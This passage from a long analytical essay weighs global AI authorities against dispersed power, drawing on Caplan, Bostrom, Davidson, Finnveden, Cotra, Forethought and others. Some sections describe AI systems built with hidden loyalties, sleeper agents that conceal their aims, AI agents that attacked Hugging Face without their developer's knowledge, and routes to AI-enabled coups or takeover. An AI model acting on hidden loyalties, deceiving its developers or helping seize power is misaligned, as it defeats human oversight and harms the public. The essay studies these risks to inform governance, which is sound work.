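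If 200 separate countries had the same rates of capture and recovery, about 18 would be under captured governments at any one time. The chance that all 200 were captured at once would be negligible, as long as their failures were mostly independent. Caplan argues that the free countries also help the others recover. A world government would put everyone under the same regime and also lower the recovery rate, r.

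The 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, and it is much more pessimistic than Caplan's view. A yearly risk of about 0.03 per cent gives a 25 per cent chance of capture over a thousand years. Constant rates are also a simplification, because a new institution may be easier to capture than an old one, and rulers are usually easier to remove just after they seize power than once they are established.

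### Rulers who need no helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In October 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The third in line obeyed, so refusal is an imperfect check, but the outcry over the dismissal helped force Nixon to resign.

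In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots. They estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers with human-level efficiency. The range is wide because estimates of how much computation a human brain performs differ by a factor of 10,000.

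A head of state could insist that military robots and administrative AI systems obey him personally. Commanders who feared a rival power might deploy these systems without settling whether they should obey the law or the leader when the two conflict. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little, because machines could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could also replace the allies who had helped him, so nobody in his circle could remove him.

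The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have its systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on to its own successors until some of them were running an army. Researchers have already made simple "sleeper agents", AI systems that conceal their aims until they can act on them. Davidson and colleagues think it would be hard at present to slip such an allegiance into a prominent model unnoticed. They expect it to become easier as AI takes over AI development, because fewer people will be watching.

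Outside auditors might detect a hidden allegiance in a developer's AI if their own AI was nearly as good. A single international project with a ban on rivals would leave the auditors far behind, which is one reason Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary. They also disagree with Caplan about how long a lead would last. They think that once AI can improve itself, a few months' head start could become a huge advantage, and whoever seized power in the leading country might end up controlling the rest of the world.

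Their report describes what the technology would allow, not how many people would try it. The same technology could also make coups harder. Governments could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, buy it from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to seize power. A well-designed system might resist a tyrant better than human officials, whom he can bribe or frighten. The danger is greatest if a leader chooses the design while few others understand what is at stake.

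### Preserving a founder's aims

Even a ruler with a loyal machine army grows old, and his heirs may have different aims. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten and built monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death the old religion gradually returned, and many of the monuments were torn down. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) suggest that Akhenaten might have made his changes last if he had had the means. They argue that AGI would supply the means, and that institutions built on it could pursue almost any set of aims for millions, and possibly trillions, of years.

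The first step is to record the aims in enough detail. A written constitution cannot settle questions its writers never thought of, but a stored mind could. The mind might be a digital copy of the founder's brain, if such copies become possible, or an AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founder. Computers can preserve such a record almost perfectly by keeping several copies and, for each digit, using the value that most copies share. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. Storing the copies on different continents keeps a local disaster from destroying them all.

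The institution must then keep acting on those aims, which is harder. AI systems have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their goals. The institution could guard against this by regularly resetting its systems to an earlier, tested state. When an unfamiliar problem came up, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, explain the facts to each in a different order and let them debate the answer. If a philosophical argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could forbid anyone to study it.

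Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It could then watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space. Nothing on Earth would then be likely to dislodge it.

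An institution would not need all this at the start. Suppose a new regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling in its first year, and its yearly risk then declines steadily, halving every 20 years. It has about a 23 per cent chance of never falling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rulers might begin this process only to stay safe for one lifetime. If AI made political and technological change many times faster, even that could require making society far more stable than any before it.

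Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a dominant institution could store its aims and defend itself, but somewhat less confident that it could keep AI systems faithful. They assume that people can solve the alignment problem, at least for AI of roughly human ability, and a dictator would need that solution too. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were acting without their developer's knowledge. A ruler with an army of such agents might soon lose power to them, but the public would not get that power back.

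### A surveillance system on standby

People trying to prevent a disaster might build some of the tools for permanent rule. Bostrom considers keeping a worldwide surveillance system on standby, but concedes that it would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which carries a risk even if its builders never intend to use it. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there when less scrupulous or more frightened people took office.

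Technical safeguards could reduce the danger. Bostrom suggests a system that works only when several independent bodies approve, and that shows officials only what they need to see. He also argues that building such a system carefully in calm times might lower the overall risk of totalitarianism, if the alternative is a cruder one that frightened governments put together during a crisis.

Whether he is right depends on how likely the crisis is and how long the system stands idle. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of such a crisis in the next 50 years, and a system built during it would have a 10 per cent chance of ending in tyranny. Waiting then carries a 5 per cent risk. A standby system with a 0.1 per cent chance of misuse each year would carry about the same risk over those 50 years. The comparison also assumes that governments would keep the safeguards when the crisis came. If they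 removed them, the standby system would become a crisis regime, and a better equipped one than governments could have built during the crisis.

Bostrom adds that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection against mass destruction. But if the resulting tyranny could last forever, the protection would have to be worth far more than if people could overthrow it after 20 years.

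### Peter Thiel's version

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, described a similar fear to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in 2025. The New World reported that Thiel said anyone who talks about existential risks should also consider the risk of a "one-world totalitarian state", because people's default political solution to all such dangers is a single world government.

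Thiel developed the idea, this time in religious terms, in four private lectures in San Francisco that September. He said the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christian prophecy associates with the end of the world, would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), a fairly sympathetic account, he named Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. He also described the United States as both the most likely founder of a world state and the most likely centre of resistance to one.

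Without the theology, Thiel's argument is close to Caplan's 2008 warning that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for world government. Thiel misrepresents Bostrom, who opposes a halt to all invention and has not endorsed world government. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his companies, and that treating regulators as servants of evil ends any honest discussion of particular rules. Lichtenberg does not accuse Thiel of insincerity. Thiel's business interests are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they do not affect Caplan's argument, which does not depend on the Antichrist.

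### How such a regime might still fall

A world government could split from within. Caplan repeats Orwell's point that an external enemy helps a totalitarian regime keep its followers enthusiastic, as the three superstates in *1984* do by fighting one another. A world government would have no external enemy, so its leaders might turn on each other or its provinces might break away. Caplan regards secession as a serious danger to totalitarian rule because each new country is another chance for freedom to reappear and make the rest of the world look bad.

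AI would weaken this objection if every machine obeyed one person. But if several founders shared power, each would have reason to want their own machines. Finnveden and colleagues think AI might solve this problem too, because rivals could agree on a compromise and build systems to enforce it. The founders would still have to trust one another until those systems were finished. Until then, they would also need soldiers and officials, who would have a strong reason to rebel if they realised they were helping to make themselves replaceable.

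The institution's aims might also drift despite the resets and tests. An instruction to protect a religion or a nation is hard to apply once the religion has divided or the nation's people have changed beyond recognition. Finnveden and colleagues admit they cannot rule out every source of drift. An institution determined to prevent drift could halt science, philosophy and social change, which would be safer for the regime but terrible for everyone else. This could work for millions of years on Earth, but to outlast the planet the institution would need better space travel than exists today, and so some technological progress.

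Evidence about ageing also counts against Caplan's emphasis on succession. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons. Immortality might still have made a large difference to Stalin or Mao, who faced no serious rivals and left office only by dying. Such rulers are rare, but a single one leading a world government could keep it in place indefinitely.

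These objections make permanent rule look less certain, but they do not show that it is impossible. Finnveden and colleagues likewise say they are arguing mainly about what is feasible, not what is likely. Perhaps hardly anyone would want to create an institution that its founders could not change. Finnveden and colleagues expect some kind of lock-in mainly because of the same arithmetic that makes capture so dangerous. If the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually.

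### Locking in good institutions

Lock-in need not be bad. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people might want to permanently protect basic human rights or ban weapons that could destroy civilisation. Some permanent rules may be necessary to stop a later generation from locking in something terrible. Under their definition, a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its settled opinions counts as locked in, even if it remains willing to listen.

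The earlier calculation made permanent capture nearly certain, but the risk can be far lower if an authority can also become permanently safe. Suppose that each year it has a 0.5 per cent chance of permanent capture and a 2 per cent chance of adopting safeguards that rule out capture for good. One or the other will eventually happen, and the chance that it is capture is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 20 per cent. That is still a high risk of a disaster that would never end, and nobody knows whether safeguards that strong are possible.

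The founders would also have to decide what to make permanent. A government in 1800 that had locked in its best ideas about human rights would probably have excluded women, and in many countries would have kept slavery. Finnveden and colleagues therefore prefer institutions that resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. Such an institution could correct its founders' mistakes, but a group that learned to manipulate voters could take it over.

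## Spreading control among many holders, and whether it would stay spread

Anyone who rejects a single authority has to explain how the world would survive an invention like Bostrom's home-made nuclear bomb. One answer is that other inventions would protect people. If thousands of laboratories and companies are free to look for a defence, one may find it in time, and no single office can block the search by mistake or for profit.

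### Inventions that cancel other inventions

Tabarrok turned this answer into a model in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. He kept Bostrom's urn but let each ball change the danger of the others. A germ that could kill billions is much less dangerous in a world with cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems, and cheap nuclear bombs would do less harm if people lived far apart. He assumes that every dangerous invention has at least one antidote of its own. He also assumes that a world with every possible technology would be safe, so the danger comes only from making discoveries in the wrong order.

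Tabarrok considers the first assumption almost certain because he estimates that there is at most one black ball for every 500 million white ones. That ratio implies many harmless inventions, but it does not show that any of them would stop a particular plague. If an accident turned the Earth into strange matter, nobody would survive to develop an antidote.

More inventors help in this model because they draw several balls at once, so a danger and its antidote may appear together. Suppose that 100 balls remain, one of them dangerous and another its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the danger comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes first about 45 per cent of the time. For N balls drawn k at a time, the formula is:

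chance that the danger comes first = ½ × (1 − (k − 1)/(N − 1))

The gain is small unless each handful contains a large share of the remaining inventions. If there were ten dangers, each with its own antidote, at least one danger would almost certainly come before its antidote in either case.

The speed of research makes more difference. Suppose a dangerous invention arrives in ten years and its antidote in thirty, and each year between them carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The total risk over those twenty years is 64 per cent. If all research went twice as fast, the invention would arrive in five years and the antidote in fifteen, and the risk would fall to 40 per cent because the world would be exposed for only ten years.

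But a new vaccine protects nobody until factories make it and clinics give it to people, and faster research does not necessarily speed up either step. If an antidote takes eight years to reach the public, the risk in this example is 76 per cent at the original pace and 60 per cent at double the pace. Even if researchers found the antidote on the same day as the danger, the risk would be 34 per cent. Attackers may not face this delay, since they need to succeed only once, while a defence may have to reach almost everyone.

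Tabarrok also considers what would be lost if people stopped inventing. He imagines an urn with only two balls, one that kills everyone and one that is its antidote. If nobody draws, people live as they do now until a natural disaster ends life on Earth. If they draw both, one after the other, they have an even chance of extinction or a much longer future. Suppose the stagnant world would last T centuries and every century counts equally. The gamble then has the higher expected value if the survivors' civilisation would last more than 2T centuries. The arithmetic is correct, but many would refuse to risk the lives of everyone on Earth on a coin toss for the sake of future people.

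He grants that slowing down a known danger while others look for its antidote would be better than drawing at random, but he doubts that governments could do it accurately. He compares a clumsy regulator to someone who, to avoid one ball, sets aside a whole handful that may include the antidote. An international ban on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, would stop companies such as GE and Hitachi from making cheaper fuel for power stations, while North Korea and Iran would probably ignore it. A global authority that could enforce the ban everywhere would remove this unfairness, but it would also make any mistake harder to repair.

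### Choosing defence

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, urged inventors to favour technologies that make defence easier than attack, a choice that Tabarrok does not trust governments to make. He called the programme "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. His examples include better air filtering, software that people can prove is secure, and other defences against physical attack, disease, hacking and false information.

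Buterin's argument is partly political. When attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who can become their ruler. Small communities can govern themselves if they are easy to defend, as the Swiss did behind their mountains. Good defences would therefore reduce both the danger from weapons and the need for a global authority. Buterin also reported nine informal online polls that asked whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI or see everyone wait ten more years for it. Most respondents in each poll preferred to wait, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. Most respondents already followed Buterin or his subject, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

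A year later he conceded that defences might not be ready in time. As a last resort, he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies each signed an approval every week. The approval would apply to every chip or to none, so the bodies could not favour one company by switching off only its rivals' chips. The scheme would still create a global power over AI, although the person proposing it is one of the best-known advocates of decentralisation.

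The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that kind of control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools much more slowly than laboratories invent them. They oppose policies that try to make AI safe by restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they create single points of failure because everyone then relies on a few companies' models and precautions.

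Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening many separate defences so that society can absorb the failure of any one. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email often cannot distinguish an advertisement from a fraud, but an email provider that sees the same message arrive in a million inboxes has a better chance of doing so. They also expect hackers' tools to help defenders, because a company can search its own software for flaws before releasing it. Their case depends on defences remaining useful against the most capable AI, so it would be much weaker if one system could soon overpower all the others, which they consider unlikely.

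### Found but not fixed

Software security gave these ideas a large practical test in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source projects use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the share of flaws that language models found in one academic test rose from under 20 per cent at the beginning of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026.

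Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By early November, it listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck also counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes.

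The comparison makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because most of the findings had not reached them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, put the number of flaws reported to maintainers but not yet fixed at 4,866. The first delay is inside Anthropic, which said in October that its staff had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Some of the checking has since moved to the maintainers, taking up their time as well. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

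Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Large companies with paid security teams may therefore be doing far better than the volunteers. If so, the protection is uneven, and attackers can target the software that nobody has had time to fix.

Glasswing supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people would be the bottleneck in repairing flaws. Neither a better model nor a global regulator would fix a volunteer's code. But the programme also weakens their case, because it relied on restricted access. Anthropic gave its model to defenders first and had made public only 19 per cent of its findings. If attackers had received the model on the same day, they could have used the unrepaired flaws while the maintainers were still reading reports. The backlog has led to few known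 attacks so far. VulnCheck linked 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them.

Cryptography presents the same problem on a larger scale. On 30 November, Anthropic published AI discoveries about lattice cryptography, a family of codes that engineers are adopting because it should resist quantum computers. Two days later, American officials responded to separate, unpublished discoveries by AI companies that affect some codes now in use. The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged managers of national security systems to replace their old codes faster.

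Two days after the officials' announcement, the mathematician Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for laying the foundations of modern cryptography, argued against slowing down such research at AI companies. She accepts that researchers should warn the owners of a vulnerable system before publishing an attack on it (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she argues that slowing the research would leave the weaknesses for somebody else to find, since nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She thinks codes deserve trust only after many independent experts have tried and failed to break them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

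The case for many holders tends to leave out the protection that a large lead might give. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects AI to gain abilities that nobody has thought to prepare for, and thinks the results might be terrifying if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. A company that finds a weakness can privately warn the people it affects only if its rivals have not found it yet, so careful disclosure works best when a few responsible developers are well ahead. Twenty equally capable laboratories would check one another's work better, but any of them could find the weakness and publish it.

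### From a small lead to a large one

The discussion so far has assumed that a world with many holders would continue to have them. Measured by income, power is still fairly widely spread. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company as much as 1 per cent, according to *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that the leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years.

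Cotra, who also helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, thinks a lead of a few months could come to matter much more. If AI systems made AI research ten times faster, a company three months ahead would be ahead by as much progress as now takes two and a half years. Its rivals would reach the same point three months later, but by then it might have used its advantage to stop them. In the meantime, there might be no other AI good enough to defend against the leader's system. Cotra writes that people might have to rely on Claude, Anthropic's model, "to protect ourselves from Claude".

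One remedy would be to keep several companies about equally advanced. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and warns that a closer race would leave less time to make the systems safe. She prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Selling the model would prevent a company from keeping its best system to itself, though buyers would still depend on the seller for the next one.

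The first project to build AGI might gain so much from its lead that it became a world government in practice. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note published by Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI. The note assumes that people can solve alignment, so that AGI does what its makers decide. The most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final say over how the AGI behaves, and over later systems that the AGI helps to build.

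The argument then requires an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI so fast that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar consider this fairly likely. The project might then automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, or sabotage its rivals to stop them. The project would decide whether to keep its power or give it away by publishing the model or handing control to political leaders. All of this assumes that others don't stop the project in the short time when they still could.

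A company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government starts with far more force and can take it over. A single government's project would have no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until it shared the technology. A project run by several governments would be harder still to stop, since it might include the whole chip industry and leave fewer strong countries outside. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore consider a joint project the most likely of the three to end up ruling the world. They still favour one, in an interim form led by democracies, because they consider it the least likely to become a dictatorship, since the other governments involved could resist one that turned authoritarian.

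MacAskill and Hadshar hold these recommendations weakly and published the note as unfinished work, as the forum version, *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), also makes clear. They accept that competitors might catch up and that shortages might slow everything down. The delays that weaken Tabarrok's model support those who expect power to stay spread. If defenders need years to turn a discovery into working protection, a project with superintelligence may also need years to turn its designs into factories and armies, which would give other governments time to react. The delay would be shorter for hacking and persuasion, which need no factories.

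Ordinary people could lose almost all their influence even if no project pulled ahead and many firms and governments shared control of AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies, much like Olson's stationary bandit, will have less reason to serve people once AI has replaced human workers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and a company that keeps human staff out of kindness may lose to one that doesn't. In this account, competition between the many holders is one of the causes of people's loss of influence.

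### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Tom Davidson had already studied a smaller version of the choice in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They asked whether Western countries should combine their AGI development in one project, which they expected to work closely with the American government. They compared the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power.

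Merging the Western companies into one project would end the race between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could prevent much of the harm from that race without a merger. They also point out that rivals have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them appear responsible.

Merging the West's AI projects could lengthen or shorten its lead over China. Pooling chips might give the West a longer lead, which it could use to pause before building superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large bureaucracy might innovate less. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

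A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more help from the state. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and might start sooner. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to protect models better against terrorists and weaker states than against China, which has the resources and the motive to keep trying. The American government could instead impose strict security on several companies.

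They worry most about concentration of power. Companies competing for customers have to offer good AI at reasonable prices, and each employs experts who can recognise misconduct at the others. A merger would remove those competitors, bring the project closer to a government led by a single president, and make it easier to hide the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues later examined. The founders could write in checks and balances, but a project that no longer had to compete could abandon them more easily than a company can abandon its customers.

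Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very unsure. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50 per cent might accept more concentration in return for even a slightly safer race. Their conclusion could also be wrong if only a merged project could protect its models from theft, or if governments could not regulate a race. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

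Hadshar and Davidson's answer cannot simply be extended to a global authority. A Western project might make racing worse because it would still have China as a rival. A project that included China could end the race, a much larger benefit than the one they weighed, but it would also remove the last independent developer able to expose or resist it. Both the benefit of less racing and the danger of concentrated power would therefore be greater, and their research does not show which would increase more.

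They do not accept that economics will force a merger. If the income from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the income equally and both make a profit. Governments could also stop a leader from getting too far ahead. One proposal would make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. If every leader had to do this, its rivals could start fairly close behind.

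### Guesses about how power might concentrate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) is an article by a pseudonymous researcher, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026. It estimates that, if superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment, there is a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up in control of humanity's future. For someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of both conditions being met, this route adds about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

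Most of the 23 per cent comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company's leader takes control without a head of government account for only about 8 percentage points, because the company would have to overcome a government that can watch it and send in the police. MacAskill and Hadshar give the same reason for thinking a company is the least likely to rule the world.

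The article says the number combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, with wide ranges. Splitting the estimate into routes helps readers see where they disagree, but the result is still a guess. Small errors in judging how governments would behave could change the total a lot, especially since no government has faced a company with superintelligence.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a larger group, 272 experts, in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers over several rounds. Experts scored the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5 if organisations carried on as usual. Concentration of power scored 3.47, while dangerous AI capabilities, racing between developers, and weapons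 and cyberattacks each scored 3.49. The differences are too small to rank the four. Asked for their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent of the experts chose concentration of power, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

The experts gave concentration an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, with a margin of error from about 12 to 25 per cent. That is close to nonplus's figure, but it covers far milder outcomes. The survey defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or damage on a similar scale to things such as democracy. Its definition of concentration also includes an unfair sharing of the benefits of AI. An expert could therefore expect such a catastrophe without expecting anybody to seize control of the world.

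The experts thought that practical, affordable efforts by governments and companies would cut the chance of racing causing a catastrophe from 17 to 7 per cent, but the chance of concentrated power causing one only from 18 to 11 per cent. They apparently regard racing as easier to control, which weakens the case for accepting a monopoly to end a race. However, Saeri and colleagues left each expert to imagine what those efforts would be.

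### A public authority or an accidental one

If one company or country might gain control anyway, it may be fairer to compare a global authority that governments design in public with one that nobody planned. Critics usually compare it with a world in which power remains divided. An unplanned authority could be just as able to make mistakes and stay in power, but without a founding treaty, outside inspectors or any duty towards people in other countries.

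Whether a public authority would reduce the risk of permanent rule for a narrow group depends on how likely one of many holders is to gain control by accident. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that one holder gains control over the rest, and a 50 per cent chance that the winner then rules permanently for a narrow group. The risk of such rule is 20 per cent. A public authority that reliably prevented any holder from winning, but had a 10 per cent chance of permanent capture itself, would halve that risk. If the chance of an accidental winner were only 10 per cent, the risk without a public authority would be 5 per cent, and creating one would double it.

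Measured against nonplus's guess of 23 per cent, a public authority would have considerable room for error at first. With the 0.5 per cent yearly chance of capture used earlier, and no way to recover, its total risk would pass 23 per cent after about 52 years. A temporary authority that lasted through the arrival of superintelligence and then gave up its powers would compare better than a permanent one.

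Governments would also have to create the public authority before anyone had an overwhelming lead. After that, they would need the leader's consent, which could be hard to get. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms in 1946, even though the American lead was temporary. If the authority were a joint laboratory, it might become the world government that people feared, with more force than any company has.

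Rules that keep several holders roughly level could avoid both kinds of authority, but someone has to enforce them. Cotra wants a third party to check that companies sell the models they use and train them to obey the law. Somebody would also have to make a leader share its weights when secrecy would bring it enormous power. A national regulator could enforce such rules on companies in its own country. If the leading developers are in the United States and China, an inspector would need access to both and some means of acting on what it found.

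## A global authority with limited and divided powers

An inspector with access to both American and Chinese laboratories would be a global authority, but its powers could be narrow. Some writers who fear a world government would accept such a body if it could stop a disaster and do little else. They disagree about how to limit it, whether through its list of powers, its voting rules, its machinery or an expiry date.

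### A body that may inspect and forbid

The simplest limit is to bar the authority from operating anything dangerous itself. It could count chips, examine training runs and order a run to stop, but it would not own models or command an army. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the fields that seem most likely to produce a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

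A reader of Forethought's essay on merging the West's AI projects doubted that forbidding AI development differs much from running it, because a regulator strict enough to decide who may train which models, and when, is already in charge. The reply was that a regulator who approves training runs still lacks sole control of a very powerful technology. This is a good answer to the fear of a coup, because a corrupt regulator would have no superintelligence of its own, but a weaker answer to the fear of honest mistakes, because one office would still decide for everyone.

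Most proposals of this kind for AI would control computing power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain that data and algorithms are easy to copy, but large training runs need thousands of specialised chips that officials can find, count and withhold. They also warn that if a regulator can switch chips off remotely, a hacker might learn to do it too. A central register of everyone's computing power would attract spies, and large companies might try to use the office that allocates chips against their rivals.

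Their main safeguard is to exempt ordinary computing. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of renting that much computing power at $100 million or more, although their own price assumptions imply about $500 million. At either cost, the rule would have affected only large companies.

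Technical progress would make it harder to keep the authority's scope narrow. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $500 million to train today will cost about $2 million in five years, even if chips get no cheaper. The authority would then have to ignore such models or lower its threshold until it was supervising universities and start-ups. Sastry and colleagues want officials to review their thresholds at least once a year, but a review can widen the authority's scope as easily as narrow it. They also recommend legal limits on what regulators may ask for, appeals to the courts, protection for whistleblowers and regular public reports. These safeguards are familiar in countries with independent courts, but a global authority would need its own court, whose independence would depend partly on who appointed the judges.

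Better technology could also help to limit the authority. Sastry and colleagues hope for hardware that gives an inspector only a yes or no on whether a computation followed the rules. Arms-control researchers have designed similar "information barriers", which let inspectors check a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. Such devices would leave inspectors with less information to steal or sell, but they would not prevent evasion. Companies already smuggle chips past American export controls, and a country that the authority cuts off has a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

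### One project to train models, many firms to sell them

Tom Davidson, who with Hadshar tentatively advised against merging the West's AI projects, has suggested a compromise. One project would do all the pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of development, which produces a base model. It would also check each model for catastrophic dangers and adapt some copies to help with its own research, but could do nothing else. More than five private companies would adapt the base models, build products and compete for customers. This would avoid a race within the West to train the largest model, and the project could not use its AI to influence public opinion or sell services to the world at monopoly prices. Davidson added that someone still needed to work out whether these limits would hold.

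The project would keep several kinds of influence even if it obeyed the limits on its powers. As the only supplier of base models, it could overcharge the companies, which would pass the cost on to their customers. It could also delay supplying a model to a firm that had criticised it. A hidden loyalty in the base model might survive in every company's products, so a single flaw could compromise all of them. The project would also have its own AI systems doing research. These would perhaps be the most capable in existence, and no outside customer would be using them and able to notice what they were doing.

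In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (2024), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt considers almost the same arrangement and remains worried. He compares a dominant AGI project to the ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner the power to rule everyone and corrupts people who mean to use it well. His main concern is any single point of control, and one project that licenses its models to many firms still has one. He would want close oversight of the decisions that keep those firms on an equal footing. A rule that every qualified firm gets the same model on the same day, at the same price, would remove much of the project's discretion, but somebody would still decide which firms qualify.

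### Several keys

Bostrom proposes that a standby surveillance system should work only if several independent parties consent, an idea he calls "structured transparency." The system would also hide names and faces from officials where possible. He thinks clever cryptography might make it effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he leaves open whether anyone could achieve this in practice.

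Cryptographers know how to divide a secret so that nobody can use it alone. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each party one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Requiring three parties takes a parabola instead of a line, and requiring k parties takes a polynomial of degree k − 1.

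Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes using a method like this to protect the weights of a jointly built model, with each founding country holding a part. A thief who stole one country's part would get nothing useful. The protection is weaker while the model is running, because the computers then need the complete weights, and the people who manage those computers might copy them. The arrangement also fails if the keyholders aren't independent of each other, for example if they are three agencies whose heads owe their jobs to the same president.

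### How many consents to require

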